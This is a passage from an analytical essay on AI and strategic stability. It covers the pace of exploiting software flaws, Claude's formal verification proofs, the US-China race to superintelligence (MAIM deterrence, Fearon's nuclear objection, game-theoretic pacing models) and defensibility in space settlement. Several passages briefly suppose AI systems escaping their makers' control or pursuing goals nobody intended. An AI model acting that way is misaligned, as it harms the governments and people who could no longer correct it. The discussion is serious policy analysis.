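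Many attackers may not be in a hurry. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, which draws on two million attack signatures, concludes that criminals who attack the internet at large do best to update their tools slowly and pick easy targets. Their stakes are also roughly constant, since one stolen credit card is worth about as much as another. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, such attackers do best to use whatever they have as soon as they can, so an approaching freeze changes little for them.

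Governments are the ones with flaws to save for later, and how soon they should use them depends on how far persistence has fallen. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that over three years researchers independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. That is less than 2 percent a year, so persistence was close to 1. If rediscovery rises in proportion to the number of flaws found, doubling that number would lower persistence only to about 0.97, and the holder in the dice example should still wait for a 4.

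For some software the change is much larger. Microsoft published about 100 flaws a month before June 2026 and 1,415 in October. If rediscovery also rose fourteenfold, persistence would fall to about 0.8, and a 3 would then be enough. This calculation is crude, because one month may be exceptional and AI may be especially good at finding the subtle flaws that spies collect. But it suggests that governments have had reason to become somewhat less patient, though not yet to use every flaw they hold.

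The public counts would show little of this in any case. They treat a flaw that a spy agency was saving as unexploited if a defender happens to fix it before the agency uses it, or if the agency uses it without getting caught.

### Access kept for a crisis

Official investigations give a better view of what governments keep in reserve. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had entered the networks of American organizations in communications, energy, transportation and water. In some networks it had kept its access for at least five years. Its targets and behavior did not fit ordinary espionage, so the agencies concluded that it was positioning itself to disrupt these services in a major crisis or conflict. China denied responsibility.

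Under the model, waiting five years is best when persistence is high and a rare event matters far more than ordinary ones. Suppose the six rolls of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6. With persistence at 1, the holder should act only on the two highest rolls. Even with persistence at 0.4, it should ignore the two lowest, whereas with the original stakes it would act on any roll. A government saving its access for a war therefore has less reason to rush than the first example implies. Axelrod and Iliev warn that a country should not judge its vulnerability by the attacks it sees in quiet times, since attackers may be saving the worst for a crisis.

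A government that sees its access disappearing can also use what remains to get deeper into a system without damaging anything. Volt Typhoon often worked through the accounts of real users, which still work after a flaw is patched. Shorter-lived access could therefore lead first to more quiet intrusions and only later, if at all, to more sabotage. Figures reported by Cybersecurity Dive may be an early sign of this. In 2025 investigators attributed the use of at least 10 previously unknown flaws to espionage groups linked to China, twice as many as in 2024. But 10 is a small number, and better detection could explain the rise.

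The most dangerous time would be a crisis in which a government expects a war and also expects the flaw it is exploiting to be patched. It may lose the access it was saving for the war before fighting starts, which gives it a reason to strike early. If the target finds the intruder first, it has to guess whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare an attack.

### What finished defenses might look like

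Cisco's researchers expect the surge in newly discovered flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. But finding flaws one by one never shows that none are left, and developers keep writing new code. A stronger defense is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program cannot fail in certain ways. Such proofs have usually taken experts years, so very little software has them.

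Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. That is too much for anyone to read, but people don't need to read the proofs to trust them. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, verified program checks each proof and rejects any invalid one, so it doesn't matter whether the AI that wrote it is trustworthy or makes things up.

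An attacker cannot get past a valid proof with more money or better AI. For the failures the proof covers, attack effectively costs infinitely more than defense, and later inventions will not reverse that. This is about as close as any existing technology comes to the permanent defensive advantage that MacAskill describes.

The coverage is still narrow. The proofs cover 239 points where test programs enter the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of chip running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They guarantee that the programs will not crash, misuse memory or fail their own internal checks, but the guarantee may not hold if real hardware behaves differently from the model. A program without any of these faults can still show a confidential file to the wrong person if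 its designers wrote the wrong rule about who may see it.

Attackers would also turn to whatever the proofs don't cover. Axelrod and Iliev count deception and insider help among the ways into a system, and a proof about software can't stop an employee from giving away a password. Old equipment is another gap. A water utility that runs its pumps with a controller from the 1990s gains nothing from verified software until somebody pays to replace the controller.

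## The race to superintelligence: fear of a lead that cannot be reversed

The shields, guards and proofs described so far would each protect one kind of position. Superintelligence might strengthen all of them within a few years, and a single country might have it first. A state that expects this has a reason to develop superintelligence before its rivals do or, if it is already behind, to stop the leader while it still can.

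### How a lead could become permanent

The argument is that a country that automates AI research first can use its AI systems to build better ones, which then do the research faster, so a small lead can grow quickly. The country can apply the results to its economy, its factories and eventually its armed forces. A lead large enough for a country to impose its will on all rivals is called a decisive strategic advantage. A country with this advantage could keep others from catching up, shield itself from retaliation and determine the international order that follows.

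Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, debate how much of this is plausible. In the volume, the political scientist Karl Mueller lists four things that believers in AGI have said it could give a state: attacks that others cannot resist, defenses that make it invulnerable, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating its rivals' politics. In the earlier model, such attacks raise the leader's chance of success, p, and such defenses lower its risk of later loss, λ. Its rivals would get neither, which is the one-sided freeze that made South attack North.

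Suppose two states race and the winner takes the whole prize, worth 16.8 if its hold is nearly permanent. A state with an even chance of winning expects 8.4, the same as the value of a secure half, so on average it gains nothing by racing instead of splitting the prize. But if it stops while its rival continues, it expects nothing, so fear of losing can be enough to keep it racing.

If the state has fallen behind and has only a 20 percent chance of winning, its prospects are worth 3.4 times one period's yield. Sabotage with a 50 percent chance of making the race even again would then be worth giving up as much as 2.5 times one period's yield. If the winner would instead face the earlier 20 percent risk of loss per period, the same sabotage would be worth less than 0.6 times one period's yield. Believing that the lead will last therefore makes stopping the leader about four times as valuable.

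### Deterring a bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang build a theory of deterrence on this second motive. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that rivals will meet any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI with preventive sabotage, and that if every state expects this, none should dare to try for a monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The sabotage could range from covertly degrading the training of a model to physically destroying data centers.

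Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM both as the default situation between states and as one that states should try to keep stable. Either claim could be true without the other. States might sabotage each other even if this made everyone less safe, or sabotage might be a good check that no government is willing to use.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a state relying on sabotage has to act before its rival's project succeeds. Afterward it may be unable to act, whereas a nuclear power can wait until it has been attacked to retaliate, because its weapons will survive. MAIM is therefore closer to a standing threat of preventive attack, like the threats against nuclear programs in China, Pakistan and Iran. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher objects that the basic threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor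 China could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

### Would China strike, and would America back down?

The most careful dissection of MAIM comes from Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China responds. He divides the argument into three premises and gives his own probability for each, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

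| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| China therefore takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as described. They also imply a 17 percent chance that China disrupts American AI and the United States does not back down. By these estimates, the threat restrains the leader in three cases for every two in which it leads to a confrontation that neither side has agreed to end.

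The first premise depends on the gap in capabilities, not on who crosses some line first. Delaney stresses that superintelligence has no sharp threshold, and that reaching it a week before China would not make the United States supreme. The size of the gap depends on both how far ahead the leader is in time and how fast AI is improving. If the abilities of both countries' systems double every year, a country that is three months ahead has systems about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If automated research shortens the doubling time to a month, the same three months make them eight times as capable. A one-week lead would then give about the same advantage as a three-month lead did before.

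China could also misjudge the gap. It can probably spy on American projects well enough to know what they have built, but predicting what a new technology will do is much harder. Delaney adds that more of China's influential figures than America's seem to doubt that today's language models can be developed into superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might realize it too late. China has reason to worry even about an American government that doesn't want to dominate it, because that government could lose control of its own system.

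Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the volume, expect the major powers to reach each milestone in AI at nearly the same time. They also think that a state with a temporary lead would be too unsure how large the lead was, or how long it would last, to attempt anything dramatic. If they are right, the first premise fails. China might instead follow closely behind while the United States does the expensive work, partly by stealing models. But Delaney notes that a country with fewer AI chips may not keep up even if it has the same models.

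For the second premise, the main reason to expect sabotage is a commitment problem. The United States could promise to leave China alone, but after gaining a decisive advantage it would no longer face the pressures that normally hold states to their promises. Delaney considers the unusual remedy of building AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks the creation of AI without this rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit on its own power.

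Delaney ranks the options for sabotage from mild to extreme: cyberattacks, unattributed damage to data centers, assassinations of researchers, conventional missile strikes, and nuclear explosions high above the United States that would destroy electronics across the country. China is much less likely to use the more extreme options. Starting with small attacks would also show Washington where China's limits are and leave time for talks. The United States might respond by expanding its AI projects in many small steps, none of them large enough to justify a strike.

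Washington would probably prefer a settlement to a nuclear war, which supports the third premise. A settlement would also be easier if China agreed to limit its own AI. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, or might not want to look weak. They could also make sabotage less effective by putting data centers underground or spreading model training over many sites.

Even if MAIM is likely, it may not be desirable. Delaney says this depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help people learn to control AI, and how one values a future shared with China compared with one dominated by the United States. The answer affects how a government should build data centers. Someone who wants sabotage to remain possible would put them in remote places and accept that foreign spies can see into them, while someone who wants the United States to win would harden them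 against sabotage.

### Fearon's objection

James Fearon, whose work on commitment problems supplied much of the theory of preventive war used so far, thinks the fear behind the race is exaggerated. He argues in his chapter that superintelligence is unlikely to let any state take much territory from a nuclear-armed country.

He argues first that nuclear weapons made a state's safety depend less on the size of its army and economy. Before 1945, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear state can destroy them without winning a battle first. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's. In an earlier era, without a strong ally, it would have been helpless against a determined great power. Now it is quite secure from invasion, although the United States has thousands more warheads,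 and it would remain so even if AI made the American economy many times larger.

Nuclear states can still fight. Fearon compares their conflicts to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and earlier conflicts to wrestling matches. The weaker side can outbid the stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake.

To escape this, the owner of a superintelligent system would need either a nearly perfect defense or a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons. The strike would require finding the rival's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons stores, and destroying them all at about the same time. The rival could add decoys, which Fearon thinks could make the search as hard as the rival likes. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation.

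An attack with many steps needs each one to be extremely reliable. If it has 1,000 independent steps and each works 99.9 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds only 37 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if each step works 99.99 percent of the time. The attacker would also have to know that the true figure was 99.99 and not 99.9, without a test that could tell them apart. These numbers are only illustrative, because real failures are not independent and an attacker could assign several weapons to each target. But even a 10 percent chance of losing several cities would deter most governments.

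A cyberattack might disable the rival's command systems instead. Fearon replies that the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. The rival could also isolate the systems more strictly from outside networks and protect its radio orders with printed tables of random codes.

Perfect defense looks even harder to him. Missiles can change course unpredictably, travel partway around the Earth in orbit, or fly among decoys. Even if a shield stopped them all, a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country, as criminals smuggle drugs, or send them into ports underwater. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

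Fearon declines to assume that AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, because no policy could protect against such an AI. He asks instead what a superintelligence still could not do. It could not predict the direction of an attack if a general chose it by tossing a coin in private. It could design a brilliant weapon, but people would still have to build factories, settle disputes between organizations and retrain an army. He makes an exception for AI that could control the minds of particular people, including foreign leaders. He has no answer to that, but thinks it would create worse problems than the loss of nuclear deterrence.

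He guesses that AGI would favor defense in ordinary warfare once more than one state had it. Better sensors and more accurate weapons help both sides, but an attacker has to cross open ground and expose itself. Widespread hacking might also discourage complicated operations by making commanders on both sides less sure they would work. But a state that had these tools before anyone else might seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or land that a nuclear state did not consider vital. For example, China might use AI to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

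If Fearon is right, the approaching freeze would mostly leave power shared among nuclear states, so a state content with its share would have little reason to attack. His main point is persuasive because the defender has many cheap ways to keep some ability to retaliate, and only one has to work. But the defender needs time to take these measures, and it might not have any if the leader moved from ordinary AI to superintelligence within months. States without nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally also have little reason to be reassured.

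The argument also addresses only part of Delaney's first premise. He counts China as losing nearly all its power if its government falls or if it merely ceases to be a great power. Nuclear weapons protect North Korea's government from invasion, but they have not made the country rich or influential. A Chinese leader who believed losing the race would leave China as safe as North Korea, but also as poor relative to the country in the lead, might still think sabotage worthwhile.

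### What leaders believe

A government may attack to prevent an advantage its rival would never have gained. The volume's editors set Mueller's chapter beside Fearon's argument, though it does not answer him directly, because Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders expect it to do. If China's leaders thought an American system was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they might strike even if Fearon could prove them wrong. Van Evera describes this kind of imagined window.

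AI companies have a strong motive to encourage such beliefs, since promises of enormous power attract investors. Mueller advises a leading state to avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces, but admits that the American government has much less influence over these claims than the companies do.

But he does not expect war. AI could cause one only if somebody wanted to attack and deterrence failed. He sees no reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes about AI than in others, unless leaders come to think that AI has made the world much more dangerous. Large attacks are the easiest to deter. Crippling America's many AI sites with missiles would take a major assault, which nobody could launch anonymously. Quiet cyberattacks and sabotage are harder to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish, but small attacks also tend to achieve less.

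Retaliating in kind may not help either, because a state that is losing the race might gladly lose its own AI projects in return for wrecking the leader's. A leader that had already built AGI could also attack others to keep its monopoly, so the danger would not end once somebody won. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Mueller later proposed a strategy for avoiding disaster whatever course the race takes.

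### A long wait or a fast race

If wrong beliefs are the danger, it matters how long states have to act on them. Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about this in the same volume.

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. Nuclear rivals could count each other's missiles, but progress in AI is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters, so states may assume the worst. She cites the period from 1945 to 1962, with its crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba, as an example of the dangers of deep uncertainty. She therefore favors moving quickly toward AGI, provided that others can observe the progress. She expects AGI, once it exists, to help leaders simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, so that fewer crises would escalate by mistake.

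Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks speed is the problem. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Competition at that pace tempts companies to cut corners. He pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a safety policy that allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. He fears crises such as a "flash war" between automated systems that escalates before people can intervene, or an attack on a state that seems close to neutralizing its rival's nuclear deterrent. Cold War governments had years to develop hotlines and a shared understanding of deterrence, but AI could change the balance within weeks or months.

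Their timelines explain some of the disagreement. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, but the leap in hacking ability in 2026 fits Brundage's forecast better. A shorter race is safer only if the yearly risk of war does not rise too much. A 3 percent risk per year gives a 46 percent chance of war over twenty years. If the race takes three years at 15 percent per year, the chance is 39 percent. At 20 percent per year, it is 49 percent, so the shorter race is more dangerous.

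Powell's condition suggests that such a rapid shift in power would considerably raise the yearly danger. A fast race also leaves less time to negotiate or to repair a threatened nuclear force. Kreps's argument depends heavily on other states being able to see each project's progress through published tests and observable computing clusters. She recognizes that a state may be at a disadvantage if it opens its projects while a rival hides its own. A race makes that more likely, so it may be hard to get development that is both fast and visible, as she wants.

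### Three sets of models

Several researchers have studied whether rivals who share a fear of superintelligence could restrain themselves. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions that advocates of an American race need: the first state to develop superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and states know this and care above all about their survival. It argues that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

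First, rivals will see a US project to build superintelligence as a threat to their existence and may attack it. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand what was coming, could not detect the project, or thought it might win the race itself. Better security would give China more reason to use force, because it could no longer keep up by stealing the research. Second, a system that could defeat every army would cause a catastrophe if its makers lost control of it, and the progress that produced such a system would most likely be too fast for research on control to keep pace. Third, whoever directed the system would have the same overwhelming power at home, which could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

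Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, a game in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better whenever q is above one-ninth, or about 11 percent. Inspections that are far from perfect could therefore still give a state enough confidence to hold back.

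The conclusion depends on the lone racer gaining little. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth 11, the state would race whatever its rival did, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by breaking an agreement. So the model supports restraint for governments that fear war and loss of control as much as Katzke and Futerman do. A government that thinks it can control the technology may have different payoffs.

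They also give an example in which a frightened state chooses to race. The state thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, but that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China builds one, which it considers just as bad. A verified agreement that cut the chance of China building one below 10 percent would reverse the choice.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyzes a series of games that start from the more pessimistic assumption. In the first, the United States and China play a prisoner's dilemma once. Cooperation by both would bring the most economic growth, but each does best to sabotage the other. Root then adds weapons that could suddenly upset the balance, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition makes competition and instability worse,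 including repeated play, which also hurts cooperation in McBride and Skaperdas's model. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root adds dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of the technology, or AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

The third model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), shows how large such a danger has to be. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The main question is whether the firms race at full speed or keep pace with safety research.

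Let full speed be one unit of capability per year, and let safety advance by g units. Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's lowers them at a rate β, which is smaller than α. The risk of disaster from racing, expressed as a constant yearly rate, is h. There are three outcomes:

- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. A firm that races gains 1 − g more capability per year than one that paces, and the extra profit outweighs the risk even if both firms race.
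- If h is between that value and (1 − g)α, both pacing and racing are stable. The firms would be better off pacing, but neither wants to slow down alone.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, a firm does better to slow down for a time even if its rival keeps racing, so universal racing is no longer stable.

If α is 20 percent, β is 10 percent and g is one-half, the two boundaries are 5 and 10 percent per year. Faster progress on safety lowers both boundaries, because racing then has less of an advantage over pacing. Patience also favors pacing if the risk grows as the firms get further ahead of safety.

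Fudenberg and Koh then allow for the fact that AI companies use their newest models internally before anyone outside sees them. A firm that breaks the agreed pace can now race unseen until its first faster model becomes public. Its rival may then race too, but can no longer close the gap. The longer the lag, the bigger the lead and the stronger the temptation to cheat. The lag decides the outcome only when the risk is intermediate, however. If the firms discount future profits at 30 percent per year and face a constant risk whenever they are ahead of safety, the formula gives these limits:

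| Yearly risk of disaster when ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 6% | About 11 months |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Pacing survives at any lag |

The lags are long because these firms earn only modest extra profits from a lead and can never use it to eliminate a rival. If a large enough lead could give a firm permanent control, it would gain much more by cheating, and the tolerable lag would presumably be much shorter. The model also leaves out sabotage and war, which would punish cheating more severely but might also punish the innocent.

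Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader eventually slows down and lets it. This would be hard to carry over to governments, because one that thinks a lead is its best protection will not willingly slow down. The firms in the model also all know how high the risk is, whereas a government that puts it at 3 percent and one that puts it at 12 percent would disagree about whether to restrain themselves at all.

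### American and Chinese policy in 2026

In 2026, support for deliberately pacing AI development grew inside the American industry. In a statement dated July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

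Chinese officials have reason to be cautious about such offers. Two years earlier, as Katzke and Futerman note, Amodei had wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. That plan also endorsed models whose workings anyone can inspect, and Kreps thinks such models could help rivals follow each other's progress. Still, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

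A race can continue even if neither government is set on reaching superintelligence first. Mueller thinks China may be content to let American companies lead and then put the technology to better use. In that case, China would want to steal their research, not destroy it. If only American companies slowed down, their lead would narrow. By Delaney's reasoning, China would then have less reason to attack them, but a narrower lead is also what American supporters of a race most want to prevent.

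## Space settlement: keeping what is claimed first

Fearon's nuclear states are safe because they can punish an attacker rather than because they can keep one out. In space, distance alone might keep attackers out. Nobody owns the stars yet, so settlers could take them without a war. If they could then hold what they reached, the order of arrival might decide who permanently controls most of the universe's resources.

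### Attacking across millions of light-years

AI researcher Millidge (2025) analyzed a hypothetical war between two civilizations with roughly equal resources, each using the energy of a whole galaxy. The attacker is in Andromeda and the defender is in the Milky Way, about 2.5 million light-years away. He assumed that both had already invented everything useful and that nothing can travel faster than light.

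The attacker could combine the output of many stars into a laser beam and focus it on a spot a few hundred kilometers across. At 10³⁵ watts, the power Millidge considers, the beam would deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about a millisecond (he says 10 microseconds, but that doesn't match his own figures). The defender would get no warning, because no light from the attack would arrive before the beam.

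But the attacker sees its targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam needs another 2.5 million years to reach them. Unlike a star, a habitat with an engine is not predictable over that time. If it changed its speed by one meter per second just after the attacker's last view of it, it could end up more than a thousand times the Earth-Sun distance from its expected position. If each shot covered a circle 300 kilometers in radius and the attacker fired a thousand shots per second, covering everywhere the habitat might be would take almost nine million years.

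Projectiles can search for their targets in flight and steer toward them, but they are slower than light, so the defender may see them coming. One traveling at 90 percent of the speed of light arrives about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. At 99 percent, the gap is about 25,000 years. Attackers would try to keep projectiles cold and dark, and defenders would surround their galaxy with sensors and clouds of dust. Millidge thinks the defenders would probably win that contest.

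The defender only has to make a projectile miss, not destroy it. If the projectile is a light-year away, changing its sideways speed by about 0.3 meters per second makes it miss by 10,000 kilometers. Even if the defender uses only light pressure, this takes hundreds of millions of times less energy than the launch did. The defender can therefore waste nearly all of its light and still use less energy than the attacker. To keep the projectile from steering back, the defender also has to blind its sensors or keep pushing until it runs out of fuel.

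Invasion ships have to slow down. A ship moving at 90 percent of the speed of light, with an exhaust speed of a tenth of the speed of light, would need about 2.5 million tons of fuel to bring one ton to a stop. At a tenth of the speed of light, it would need only 1.7 tons, but the crossing would take 25 million years. Millidge expects braking to take thousands of years, during which the ship would point its exhaust at the defenders. A magnetic sail would save fuel, but friction would make it glow in all directions. Any invaders who survived would then face a civilization with all its industry close by.

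Millidge concludes that the attacker would lose more in a war like this than it could gain. He expects most galaxies to stay with whoever settles them, perhaps after short wars between settlers who arrive at about the same time.

### Prepared defenders and easy targets

This conclusion applies only to a defender that prepared long before the attack. Because a beam could easily hit industry built around stars, such a defender would take hydrogen out of the stars and divide it among billions of habitats on changing orbits, with spare factories, spare sensors and weapons for retaliation. This takes a lot of resources. Messages also take longer to travel between widely scattered computers, so the defender can't think as quickly or deeply as it could with a dense cluster.

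Millidge leaves out espionage, diplomacy and alliances. He says he is not a physicist and could be wrong about details. An attacker that wanted to harm its neighbor, rather than profit from it, might also keep bombarding it for millions of years.

The main exception is a young civilization. Humans all live on one planet, whose position anyone can predict far in advance, so a mature civilization could destroy them with few resources and without warning. It has a motive to attack early, because humans will be much harder to hit once they have spread out. But an attacker needs at least two years per light-year of distance, one for light from the new civilization to arrive and at least one for the attack to travel back. Wiblin, who presents Millidge's analysis for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, thinks people could almost certainly have backups scattered around the solar system within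 1,000 years. If so, only attackers within 500 light-years could notice human civilization and strike in time. More distant attackers would have to strike any planet with signs of life. Earth has shown such signs for hundreds of millions of years, and Millidge takes its survival as some evidence that no hostile civilization is nearby.

The writer Gwern takes the opposite view in *Colder Wars*, arguing that mutual deterrence will fail in space and that preemptive strikes are almost guaranteed. That is more plausible at short range. If the same laser were aimed at a habitat 10 light-years away instead of 2.5 million, the attacker's information would be 20 years old when the beam arrived, and the beam would need about 75 minutes to cover everywhere the habitat might be. The habitat would have to move much faster or hide. Millidge thinks defenders still have an advantage between neighboring stars,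 but only a small one.

This weakens MacAskill's leading example, which concerns star systems. A small defensive advantage would not make their ownership permanent, because an attacker with somewhat more resources could overcome it. The case for near-permanent ownership is much stronger if one owner holds a whole galaxy than if rivals divide it.

### A short contest for very long ownership

Wiblin infers that the long-run division of the universe's resources will depend almost entirely on a fairly brief settlement phase of a few million years. What happens in the next few centuries, including whether people fall under a tyranny before they spread into space, could therefore have permanent effects.

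For distant targets, waiting for a faster ship can be better than launching as soon as possible. Suppose one group leaves Earth at 90 percent of the speed of light, and another waits ten years for ships that travel at 95 percent. The second group overtakes the first after about 171 light-years, so it is the first to reach almost everything in the galaxy beyond the nearest stars.

Ordinary impatience also weakens the incentive to race. At the 5 percent discount rate used earlier, applied yearly, a star system that starts to yield benefits in 100 years is worth 0.6 percent as much as one that starts today. Few governments plan that far ahead. The actors most likely to race to claim star systems are those who expect to live a very long time or who want their ideology to outlast them.

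How much groups gain by racing also depends on how people allocate star systems. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares three ways to do this. If whoever arrives first keeps a system, the groups with the most power when settlement begins get nearly everything. If systems are auctioned, the richest groups at that time can turn their wealth into permanent control. A planned allocation could follow some principle of fairness, but a mistake in the principle could also be permanent.

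None of these procedures removes the reason to compete beforehand. An auction gives groups a reason to get rich before it takes place, and a planned allocation gives them a reason to gain influence over whoever writes the plan. But trying to get rich or win a vote is usually less dangerous than trying to shoot down a rival's ships.

MacAskill says sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. Whoever first controlled a large part of that output could therefore try to settle all of them at once. The decisive contest might take place around the Sun and end before any ship reached another star.

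### How a head start grows

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. A swarm of solar collectors orbiting the Sun could capture much more. The collectors could power machines that mine asteroids and turn the material into more collectors, which would power more machines.

Suppose the area of the collectors grows 80-fold in four years, doubling about every seven and a half months. If the first builder spent $500 million to start, a rival starting four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up immediately. The rival might also have little warning, because a swarm growing at this rate is only one-eightieth complete four years before it is finished.

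The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which nobody knows. The table shows how long a million tons of machinery would take to grow to 10²³ kilograms, about a third of Mercury's mass. The last column shows how much bigger a project would be than an identical one that started a year later.

| Doubling time | Time to reach a third of Mercury's mass | Advantage from starting a year earlier |
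|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 years | 4,096 times |
| 7.6 months | 29 years | 3 times |
| 1 year | 47 years | 2 times |
| 5 years | About 230 years | 1.15 times |

A year's lead is therefore either overwhelming or almost worthless. None of the machinery exists yet, and the fast cases also leave out practical limits such as waste heat and scarce materials for computers and engines.

A builder might try to keep the early stages secret by describing its collectors as the power supply for an asteroid mine, turning the thin panels edge-on to Earth, or working on the far side of the Sun. But developing machines that can copy themselves in deep space would probably take a larger effort than the Apollo program, and an effort that large would be hard to hide. Once several countries had such machines, each would also have a strong reason to use them immediately, so it seems unlikely that one would start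 several years before the others.

Growth on Earth might decide the contest before space settlement does. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economy in which AI does the work and growth speeds up because more output pays for more AI and robots. In its simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. A country that starts with 60 percent of world output would have 86 percent once its own output had grown tenfold, and 98 percent once it had grown a hundredfold. If the country and the rest of the world instead grew at the same steady rate, its share would stay at 60 percent.

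The best objection is that other countries can copy the leader's technology. Blocking this would take a large government effort, and American AI companies would want to sell their services to factories in Germany and elsewhere. Forethought is unsure whether the leader could prevent copying. If it could, it would probably dominate space too. Otherwise, space would matter more, because a country that was behind on Earth might overtake the leader by using sunlight that never reaches the planet.

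### A growing lead is not a safe position

An actor can gain from rushing to settle space if its lead compounds, meaning that being ahead helps it get further ahead, or if its position is defensible, meaning that others cannot take it without using an unreasonable amount of resources. Either condition can hold without the other.

Suppose there are 100 good orbits for collectors, two states can each fill ten per year, and whoever fills an orbit keeps it. If they start together, each gets 50. If one starts a year late, it gets 45 and the other gets 55. Now suppose each state's machines double every 7.6 months, so a one-year lead means the earlier state always has three times as many as the later one. The earlier state would then get about 75 orbits and the later one about 25. If nobody could defend an orbit, the earlier state would still reach 75, but might lose them afterward.

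A compounding lead may be more dangerous without good defenses. The follower can stop the leader most easily at the beginning, so it has a reason to attack early. The leader knows this, so it has a reason to disable its rivals as soon as it can. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* says that even a small nation with a long enough head start in AI could outgrow everyone else, but only if others did not attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo.

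Collectors around the Sun could be hard to defend even without a war. A rival could put its own panels closer to the Sun and shade the ones behind them. At half the distance, each panel also gets four times as much light. Moving closer helps until the panels get too hot to work, so a latecomer with more heat-resistant materials could take the light from an early builder. A swarm of collectors near the Sun is also easier to find and hit than a habitat in another galaxy.

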